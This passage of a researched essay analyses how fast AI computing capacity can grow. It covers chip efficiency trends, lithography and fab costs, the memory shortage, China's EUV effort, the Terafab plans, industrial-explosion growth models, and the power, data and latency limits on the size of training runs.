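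The claim that chips "no longer improve" is still too strong. A factor of 2.7 within one format is a real gain for anyone who uses that format, as most developers do. Performance per dollar kept rising too. Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the length of its numbers, so doubling the speed by halving the length doesn't count as a gain. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and by this measure does about 200 times the work, or 37 times as much per dollar. Dettmers could fairly reply that the P100 had no tensor cores, and that the adjustment is too small because the circuitry needed grows with the square of the numbers' length. Some of the 37-fold gain therefore comes from the one-off features he lists.

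Fu is probably right about the waste, but eliminating it would be a limited, one-time gain. Software that used every operation instead of 20% would make training five times cheaper. The figure for answering users is less informative, because memory often limits speed there and full use of the arithmetic may be impossible. But software seems to leave memory underused too. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a server with eight Blackwell chips whose memory could in theory deliver about 3,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second to one user of the model GLM-5. Real servers are much slower, mostly because the chips repeatedly pause to start and coordinate many small programs.

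Improvements to the whole system can also be much larger than improvements to a chip's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times more output per megawatt from Blackwell than from the H100's generation on one model, DeepSeek-R1, and up to ten times more again from Rubin. These are a seller's best cases. They combine faster memory, better links between chips and four-bit numbers, so they can't come from the 47% alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an independent source, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, and it rose by nearly 80% per unit of arithmetic.

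Dettmers seems right that many of the recent gains came from one-off changes, but so far he seems wrong about how soon those changes would run out. Two orders of magnitude of improvement remain before conventional transistors reach their estimated limit. His best argument against counting on that improvement is that transistors are shrinking more slowly and memory isn't keeping up. This makes slower progress likely, but it doesn't show that progress will end in 2027.

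### Cannell's forecast for 2028

At the end of 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do a hundred times as many. He expected about a factor of two from better transistors and a factor of five from better circuits for multiplying low-precision numbers.

The obvious baseline is the A100, which did 312 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, or twice that in eight-bit, and drew 400 watts in its main data-centre version. How well the forecast has done depends on which formats one compares:

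| A100 compared with Rubin | Gain per joule |
|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit on both | 2 times |
| Eight-bit on both | 4.5 times |
| Sixteen-bit on the A100, eight-bit on Rubin | 9 times |

The table includes cooling and networking for Rubin but not for the A100, so the true gains are a little larger. Cannell assumed chips would use shorter numbers, so the last row is the fairest test, and by that measure chips have nearly reached the tenfold gain ahead of time. For work that needs sixteen-bit numbers, the gain is only twofold. A hundredfold gain by 2028 looks out of reach, since it would take another factor of 11 within about two years. Cannell's odds for the tenfold and hundredfold gains both look well judged.

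### Other kinds of chip

Ho and colleagues left out four alternatives to the conventional chip: computing inside the memory, analogue circuits, computing with light, and reversible circuits. Each aims to reduce a different part of the energy a chip uses. None has much of a market yet, and the 24 chips in Epoch's sales analysis, which runs to the end of 2025, are all conventional digital designs.

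In-memory computing keeps each weight where the chip uses it, so the chip doesn't have to move it. The analogue version stores weights as the conductance of tiny devices in a grid. The chip applies voltages along the rows, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. The grid therefore does many multiplications in one step. But noise limits the precision, and converting signals between analogue and digital form cancels part of the saving. In 2023 IBM measured up to 12.4×10¹² operations per joule on an analogue chip with 35 million such devices. That is less than twice the Rubin figure, on a chip that could hold only a tiny fraction of a large model. In-memory computing addresses the right problem, the movement of data, but has yet to show an advantage at the scale of a useful AI system.

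Light is attractive for links between chips because it can carry data without charging a long wire, but computing with it is harder. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter published results for an optical processor that ran standard neural networks at nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It did 65.5 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8×10¹² per joule, half the Rubin figure. The multiplication used little energy, but electronics still had to prepare the inputs, read the outputs and store everything in between.

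Reversible computing has by far the most room in theory and the least to show in practice. An ordinary circuit throws away the charge on a wire every time it switches. Besides not erasing bits, a reversible circuit recovers most of the energy by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. If the voltage rises over a time much longer than the wire needs to charge, the loss is roughly

energy lost = capacitance × voltage² × (charging time of the wire ÷ time taken)

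Vaire Computing, a start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits. That demonstrates the principle in silicon, but a test circuit is still far from a processor that can run an AI model. Under the formula, a circuit that takes a hundred times as long over each step loses a hundredth as much energy per step, but it also does a hundredth of the work in a day. Its owner would need a hundred times as many circuits to do the same work, so reversible chips would be economical only if they became very cheap.

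## Whether chips can be made more cheaply or without today's lithography

Cheaper chips would also take AI further, even if their design never improved. Most hopes for cheaper chips involve replacing the machines that print circuits. Those machines strongly affect how many chips the world can make and how small the circuits are, but they account for little of the price of an AI chip.

### How light sets the size of a circuit

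A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes the cycle. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and alter the electrical behaviour of what remains. A modern chip can have a hundred layers and take thousands of steps. The printing step, lithography, limits how closely the lines can sit:

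smallest half-spacing = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-spacing is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the way the light falls on the pattern. For tightly packed lines printed in one exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with an aperture of 0.33 the limit is

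0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10.2 nanometres

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | What ASML quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. (Names like "2 nanometre" are labels for generations of chips, and the lines on such a chip are much further apart than that.)

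Shorter wavelengths would allow finer lines, but they deliver the same energy in fewer photons, which makes the exposure less even. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV one. At a typical EUV dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a spot 10 nanometres across receives about 2,000 photons, with random variation of about 2%. Halving both the wavelength and the width of the spot would cut the number of photons to an eighth at the same dose and raise the variation to about 6%. With billions of spots on a chip, some would get too little light to print properly. A stronger dose fixes this but requires a longer exposure or a brighter light source.

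### What the machines and factories cost

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the price of an EUV machine at around $250 million. The machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to produce. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* gives a range of $200 million to $300 million and reports that ASML builds only about 70 machines a year. Samsung's recent order of roughly 20 works out at about $365 million each, which is above that range, so the order may include some high-aperture machines or other costs.

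A quarter of a billion dollars sounds like a large part of the cost of a chip. But the machine prints a lot of wafers. Suppose it lasts five years, runs 80% of the time and exposes 150 wafers an hour:

$250 million ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × 150 wafers) ≈ $48 per exposure

If a leading chip needs 20 EUV exposures, they add about $950 to the cost of each wafer. A wafer holds about 60 pieces of silicon of the largest size, and NVIDIA's biggest chips use two each, so the EUV machine adds about $32 per chip. Even if half the chips were faulty and upkeep doubled the cost of the machine, it would add only about $130 to a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

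The cost of factories is harder to dismiss. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Each generation of chips has needed more expensive factories than the last. For decades transistors still got cheaper, because the number on a wafer grew faster than the cost of the wafer. But in 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures suggesting that the cost of a transistor stopped falling around 2012.

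Press reports of TSMC's prices, which the company doesn't publish, fit that picture. They put a wafer at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one, while TSMC claims a gain in density of about 15%:

1.5 times the price ÷ 1.15 times the transistors = 1.3 times the price per transistor

The new transistors are still worth buying because they use less energy and switch faster. But making circuits smaller no longer automatically makes transistors cheaper, so anyone who expects chips to become far cheaper needs another reason.

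### The seller's share

AI chips might become cheaper without any advance in engineering, because their makers charge far more than the chips cost to produce. Epoch AI has estimated that NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, while NVIDIA's chief executive has said a Blackwell chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the buyer pays about five and a half times the production cost. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year up to the end of 2025, so selling chips at cost would raise it by as much as a little over four years of progress at that rate.

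Selling chips at cost would cut the price of a data centre by a smaller factor than the price of the chips, because a data centre also needs buildings, cooling, cables and power equipment. If chips make up half the bill, the total would fall by about 40%, and the same budget would buy 1.7 times as much computing power. Some of the difference between price and cost pays for designing the next chip and writing the software. Google and Amazon already avoid paying part of NVIDIA's profit by designing their own chips, though they still pay the factories and memory makers.

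Lower prices don't by themselves create more chips. If NVIDIA cut its prices tomorrow, the world would have the same number of chips next month, though their owners might change. In the longer run, low prices could even reduce supply, because high profits persuade companies to build factories. A developer trying to get ahead of the others could get more chips for its money by avoiding NVIDIA's profit margin, but the margin affects the total amount of AI the world can run mainly through how much new production it attracts.

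### The memory shortage

Memory made up nearly half of that $6,400, and it has since become scarce. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, a major South Korean producer, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company took in a record $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle* reports that 14 large customers signed these agreements and that, counting orders still under negotiation, the company considers its memory practically sold out until 2029.

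SK Hynix kept 83.3 trillion won of its 104.6 trillion won in revenue as operating profit, so customers paid nearly five times its operating costs. If memory prices have tripled since Epoch made its estimate, the B200 would now cost about $12,000 to make, and cheaper circuit printing would not reverse that increase.

SK Hynix has an interest in making customers worry about memory supply in 2030, because worried customers sign long contracts. Memory shortages have also turned into gluts before, and the company lost money as recently as 2023. Still, a new factory takes years to build, so supply can't respond quickly even to profits like these. If memory limits how many AI systems companies can assemble, extra processors will go unused. A cheap method of printing logic circuits won't add much computing power unless it also works for memory or something else relieves the shortage.

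### Other ways to print a pattern

High-aperture EUV, an improved version of the current method, is the most advanced of the alternatives. ASML has delivered machines, and Intel was the first buyer. Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the half-spacing by a factor of 1.67, so up to 2.8 times as many features fit in the same area. The machine's reported price is about $380 million. If it is as fast as the standard machine, one exposure costs about $72, compared with $48 on the standard machine, so it saves money only on layers that would otherwise need at least two exposures.

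The larger mirrors also halve the area that one exposure covers, from 858 square millimetres to 429. NVIDIA's largest pieces of silicon are around 800 square millimetres, so designers would have to split them up or join two exposures with extreme accuracy. This makes the new machine less attractive for the chips AI developers most want.

xLight, an American start-up, wants to keep ASML's mirrors and replace the lamp. Its planned source is a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets that make them swerve and give off EUV light. One laser could feed several machines. The United States government offered the company up to $150 million in December 2025.

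A brighter source would be valuable because very little of the light reaches the wafer. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so after a dozen reflections perhaps 1% is left. A whole wafer needs about 21 joules at the dose given earlier. A 250-watt source delivers 2.5 watts to the wafer, so the exposure takes 8.5 seconds, plus the time needed to move the wafer. Four times the power would cut the exposure to about two seconds. The physics behind xLight's approach is solid, since research laboratories have run free-electron lasers for decades, but nobody has yet shown one working reliably in a chip factory.

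Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it would use a particle accelerator to print circuits with X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV, and that it would run its own factories. It showed images of features about 12 nanometres wide and said it could cut the cost of a leading wafer to around $10,000 by the end of the decade, from a projected $100,000. Printing fine lines is much easier than making working chips. The company would also have to show that it can align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres, with few faults, at hundreds of wafers an hour.

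The promised saving of $90,000 a wafer also looks doubtful. If EUV exposures add only about $950 to the cost of a wafer, replacing them with X-ray exposures can't by itself save more than that. Most of the saving would have to come from skipping the extra steps that future chips might need, running factories differently or taking less profit, all of which may be possible.

Nanoimprint avoids the wavelength problem by pressing a patterned stamp into a soft coating. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023. The company says it can print lines 14 nanometres wide and has suggested that its price would have one digit fewer than that of an EUV machine. Because the stamp touches the wafer, a speck of dust can ruin the pattern or damage the stamp, which then repeats the fault in later prints. Memory chips tolerate this better than processors do because they contain spare rows that can replace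 faulty ones. That makes nanoimprint worth watching during a memory shortage, but Canon has not yet shown that a large factory depends on it.

### Stacking layers and linking older chips

Stacking layers of cells on top of each other can also make chips cheaper. Storage chips of the kind used in phones now have more than 300 layers. The factory deposits all the layers and then etches holes through the whole stack at once, so most of the expensive patterning happens only once, however many layers there are.

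Each layer of transistors in a processor has its own complicated pattern, so a second layer needs nearly as many steps as the first. Stacking two layers might therefore halve a chip's area without halving its cost. Heat is also an obstacle, because the lower layer has to lose its heat through the upper one, and making the upper transistors can damage those underneath. Stacking does shorten the wires, which saves energy, and it already lets chipmakers place memory close to a processor. It therefore helps AI mainly by making chips better, and does much less to make them cheaper.

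Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, hopes for large gains from denser chip layouts. iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) describes Huawei's Logic Folding technique, which the company says shortens signal paths and packs transistors more tightly. Huawei already sells a phone chip that uses the technique, and expects to reach the density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031. The phone chip shows that the technique works in a product, but the density target is only a forecast by the company that stands to benefit.

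Chinese factories also print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. Four interleaved sets of lines, each with a half-spacing of 36 nanometres, can produce a half-spacing of 9 nanometres, which is finer than one pass of standard EUV can print. Every extra pass adds steps and another chance of misalignment. The Korea Herald reports claims of nearly 3-nanometre capability in China, though most advanced production there remains at about the 7-nanometre level. An industry official told the paper that the economics "simply don't work".

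That may be true for a phone maker with competitors but not for a government that can't buy anything better. The best evidence is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's own AI chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis calculated that it does about 1.7 times as much sixteen-bit arithmetic as a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. It draws 559 kilowatts against the rack's 145, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. At Cannell's price of $2,000 a year for a kilowatt with cooling, it costs about $630,000 a year more to power than Blackwell racks doing the same amount of arithmetic. That is noticeable but not ruinous for a machine reported to cost around $8 million. Older chips in large numbers can therefore replace newer ones if electricity is plentiful. They still need memory, though, and if they cost more to make per unit of computing, using more of them can increase total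 computing without making it cheaper.

### China's EUV machine

China may be able to build its own EUV machines instead of working around ASML's monopoly on them. According to Reuters, scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced system is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025.

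China's government aimed to make chips with its prototype lithography machine by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can move faster because it knows the method works and can take parts from old machines, but it can't build hundreds of machines from second-hand parts. China's prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because researchers have struggled to match the mirrors made by ASML's German supplier, Zeiss.

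Experts disagree about how much work remains. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline". Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for mass production was unlikely within the next decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never managed to build one.

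Chinese work on the light source is still far from complete. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company Langdao Silex showed a source with an output of just over 15 watts at a trade fair, without switching it on. By the calculation given earlier, 15 watts would take well over two minutes to expose a wafer. The real time would probably be longer, because the company seems to have measured the light where it is produced, before any of it is lost. The company expects to need another three to five years to bring the technology to market.

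James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that China's toolmakers are aiming to make only five DUV machines a year, against ASML's 130, even though these are simpler than EUV machines. So a successful Chinese EUV machine would probably affect who can make advanced chips long before it affected how many the world makes.

### A factory for a terawatt

Elon Musk's Terafab, a project of Tesla and SpaceX, is the largest attempt to solve the problem by building more manufacturing capacity. Intel joined in April, according to International Business Times' *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). The project would make and package processors and memory in one Texas facility, starting with a pilot plant and growing to 100,000 wafers a month, then a million. A million wafers a month is about 70% of TSMC's output, according to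 HotHardware's *Elon Musk Says Terafab Mega AI Chip Factory Will Be The Largest*. The aim is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power.

Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" and said he didn't know whether the project would meet it.

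A terawatt of Rubin chips at 2.5 kilowatts each would be 400 million chips. A million wafers a month could supply about 360 million a year if every wafer went to processors and none had faults. But each Rubin chip also carries about 300 gigabytes of memory, and a memory wafer yields perhaps 1,600 gigabytes, enough for five or six chips. If the million wafers have to cover both, about 850,000 must go to memory, and output falls to roughly 140 gigawatts of chips a year. This is only a rough check, because Musk's own chips could use much less memory than NVIDIA's. Even so, 140 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would add nearly a billion brain-equivalents annually at Carlsmith's central estimate.

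The announced budget looks less plausible than the planned wafer output. The companies announced a cost of about $25 billion, while analysts cited by HotHardware thought it could reach $300 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the initial investment alone at $16.8 billion. If all million wafers needed 20 EUV exposures each, the factory would need about 230 EUV machines. They would cost $57 billion, more than twice the announced budget, and take up more than three years of ASML's production. Memory wafers need fewer EUV exposures, so the factory would need fewer machines, but the order would still be very large for ASML, which has other customers.

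### Factories that build factories

All these plans depend on skilled people to build and run the factories, and the number of skilled people grows slowly. *The industrial explosion*, an essay published by Forethought, describes how this could change. If AI could direct the work and robots could do it, the factories could make more robots, which could build more factories, and the economy could keep doubling without waiting for the human workforce to grow.

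Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases. First, people would follow instructions from AI systems. Then robots and factories would reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally machines would assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for this kind of feedback is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory makes as much as the first, whereas a second team of researchers may only repeat the first team's findings.

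In a simple model with one kind of factory, growth depends on how quickly the factory can pay for a copy of itself:

growth rate = (yearly output − materials − wear) ÷ value of the factory

In Forethought's July 2026 interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder, a physicist turned biosecurity researcher, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He estimates that the economy could double roughly every year if labour were free, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. He doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

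Earlier figures from Forethought suggested that energy captured on Earth could power 300,000 times as many AI chips as today. Growth on that scale takes about 18 doublings:

| What doubles | Time to double | Time to grow 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | 15 years | 270 years |
| Robot production today | 3 years | 55 years |
| Economy with free labour (Binder) | about 1 year | 18 years |
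| The weekly case | 1 week | 18 weeks |

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three periods of steady growth, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. If another change sped growth up by as much as either of the last two, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. This history makes very fast growth less far-fetched than it sounds, but two earlier jumps are weak evidence that there will be a third.

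Living things can double in number within a week, though that rate may seem absurd for machines. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the Forethought essay notes that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and suggests breeding biological robots that would build the ordinary factories. The example shows that physics allows fast reproduction, but not that anything can reproduce a chip factory that quickly. Flies also find their food ready-made.

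The time it takes to build a factory makes short doubling times very hard to achieve. If construction were instant, each factory would have to produce about 0.7 copies of itself a year for the number of factories to double every year. If construction takes two years, the factories finished today were started when there were only a quarter as many factories, so each has to start about 2.8 copies a year. With weekly doubling and two-year construction, each would have to start around 10³¹ times as many copies as it would if construction were instant. Weekly doubling is therefore impossible unless the machines can build a complete factory in days.

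Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* describes the same kind of delay in today's robot industry, where output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply, but precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, which would take about 15 years to reach if output kept doubling every three years, or five years if it doubled every year. Epoch expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows.

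According to a note above the forum copy of Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026), Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion could happen but does very little to show whether it will. The analysis depends most on the assumption that labour is free, and robots that can replace every worker in a mine, a refinery and a building site don't exist yet. Binder answers part of the note's objection by arguing that competition makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth for long.

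Chips may be among the last products to benefit. An average for the whole economy includes a lot of steel, concrete and transport, where copying an existing plant is fairly simple. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, some of which only one company can make, and a chip factory also depends on very pure chemicals and on staff who can find the cause of a tiny fault. Robots would have to copy that whole chain before the number of chips could double as fast as the number of warehouses. AI might learn the missing skills quickly, but it would have to learn many of them by running real production lines, where each batch of advanced chips takes months to finish.

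## How large a single training run can be

Making more chips doesn't by itself produce a bigger model, because a training run needs a great many of them working on the same weights for months. The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP in the run = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds

The share is well below one because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30%. At that rate, the one-gigawatt Rubin site could do this much in four months:

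400,000 × 17.5×10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 1.04×10⁷ ≈ 2.2×10²⁸ FLOP

That is for eight-bit arithmetic. In sixteen-bit, the same site would manage about 5×10²⁷.

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a person's brain performs while they grow up. The gigawatt run would be more than 40 times larger than Grok 4's, equal to 22,000 human upbringings. Estimates for individual models are rough because developers rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the range it gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans nearly a factor of ten.

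OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably had the largest training run so far. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for four months at 30% of their peak eight-bit speed, they did about 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4's training used. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online.

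A developer could also make a run larger by letting it go on for years, but that soon stops making sense. Whoever starts later gets better chips and better methods, and can overtake a run that began earlier. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run from the trends in algorithms, chip prices and budgets. In the simplest version, a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can't upgrade anything along the way, so waiting trades time for quality. The best length is then

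years = 1 ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With the elevenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the longest sensible training run is five months. If budgets stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved, it would be eight months. Runs of several years would make sense only if progress elsewhere had nearly stopped.

### The limits Epoch AI forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, making a separate estimate for each resource that might run short.

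| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s' worth | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰, most likely 9×10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | no fixed supply | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

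Together, these limits would allow a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. The largest runs would also reach that size in 2030 if they grew fourfold a year from 2024. That trend implies about 8×10²⁶ FLOP for 2026. If the rough figure for Astra is right, developers are slightly ahead of the trend and need a little over threefold growth a year to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before anything else. It based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100 chips and 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP uses about 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, eight-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

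Chips have improved faster than Epoch AI expected. Data centers using NVIDIA's Rubin chips would need about 5 gigawatts to do the same seven-month run at 30% utilization, so 2026 hardware already matches what Epoch AI expected in 2030. This estimate relies on NVIDIA's own power figures and assumes training in eight-bit format. In sixteen-bit format, the same run would need more than 20 gigawatts.

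Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the computing power of 760,000 H100s. Four months of sixteen-bit training there would provide about 2.4×10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site listed for January 2028, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Filled with Rubin chips, it would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, well within the range Epoch AI had given for 2030.

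Plans for single sites are less reliable than the trend. In December 2025 the largest site could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027, about eleven times as many. Epoch AI's newer list puts the site at the equivalent of 890,000 H100s in February 2027, only about 2.4 times the capacity of the largest site when Lee wrote, and shows no later expansion.

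A developer that can't get enough power in one place can spread a run over several. The distance between them matters little. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre joined data centres across the United States, each update of the weights would need two trips round it, taking 110 milliseconds in total, so 300 days would leave time for about 240 million updates. Epoch AI calculates that this would allow a run of 6×10³¹ FLOP. Network capacity is a tighter constraint, since a single 2024 switch would need five seconds to send the updates for a model with 16 trillion weights, but owners can lay more fibre and add switches. OpenAI has already spread a run this way for GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect saying that no single cluster was big enough for the model.

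The cost of new power stations wouldn't rule out a large run either. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for a run would cost about 20% as much as the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient. Time is the harder problem, because transmission lines take about ten years to build and new plants in the United States wait around five years for a grid connection.

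**Chips.** Epoch AI named two bottlenecks in chip production, advanced packaging and fast memory, and the shortage described earlier supports its concern about memory. Its estimate also assumed that one developer could devote about a quarter of the world's supply to one run, which now looks high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. It also concluded from press reports that most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If a developer with 12% of the world's chips gave a quarter of them to one run, it would use 3% of the total. The central estimate for 2030 would then fall from 9×10²⁹ FLOP to about 10²⁹. This limit is partly a matter of choice, because a developer could postpone its experiments to make room for a larger run.

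**Text.** Here a gigawatt run would already be in difficulty. A rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, after the 2022 model that established it, says that a run makes the best use of its computation with about 20 tokens of data for every weight. Each weight costs about six FLOP per token, so

FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

| Run | FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's size | 5×10²⁶ | 40 trillion |
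| One gigawatt for four months | 2.2×10²⁸ | 270 trillion |
| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 2×10²⁹ | 800 trillion |

Epoch AI estimated that the whole indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. FineWeb, a public dataset, kept only about 15% of its raw text after junk was filtered out, and the same standard would leave 75 trillion tokens of the web. The gigawatt run would have to use all of it between three and four times. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from them.

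Models can also write their own training data. Epoch AI reasons that letting a model think step by step takes about ten times as much computation per answer, and makes the answer as good as one from a model trained with ten times as much computation. Those better answers could then train the larger model. Generating them would take about as much computation as the training itself, so the total cost would double. That is affordable, but in 2024 nobody had yet shown it working for a whole large run, and Epoch AI left such data out of its forecast. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

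### The latency wall

Latency, the delay before a result arrives, sets a limit that extra chips can't remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate it for a run of three months:

1. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. With 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and one pass in each direction, a training step takes at least 400 multiplications in a row.
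2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time in which a chip can start and finish even a tiny multiplication, and the rest goes on passing the result to other chips. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
4. Each step processes a batch of about 4 million tokens, so the run can get through 8.8×10¹⁵ tokens.
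5. By the Chinchilla formula, 0.3 × (8.8×10¹⁵)² is about 2×10³¹ FLOP.

The obvious escape is a bigger batch, since chips can process all the examples in a batch at the same time. Doubling the batch doubles the tokens and so quadruples the limit. But a batch works a bit like an opinion poll. Its examples show which way to adjust the weights, and once the answer is clear, asking more of them adds little:

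improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the updates computed from individual training examples differ. A batch of that size gets half the improvement possible in one training step, a batch ten times larger gets 91%, and one a hundred times larger gets 99%. Once a batch reaches the noise scale, using ten times the computation per step less than doubles the progress.

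As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect and larger batches become useful again. Nobody knows how quickly the useful batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume slow growth, but researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported much faster growth. If DeepSeek's trend held for the largest models, the latency limit could rise as high as 3×10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. The limit is not firm, because it can move by five orders of magnitude depending on one poorly measured trend. Epoch AI's estimate assumes longer delays but batches of 60 million tokens, and its range includes 2×10³¹ FLOP.

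Chips start to waste time long before a run reaches that point. To spread a run over more of them, engineers have to cut each multiplication into smaller blocks. Multiplying two square blocks of numbers, each n wide, takes n³ small multiplications and moves about 3n² numbers:

multiplications per number moved = n³ ÷ 3n² = n ÷ 3

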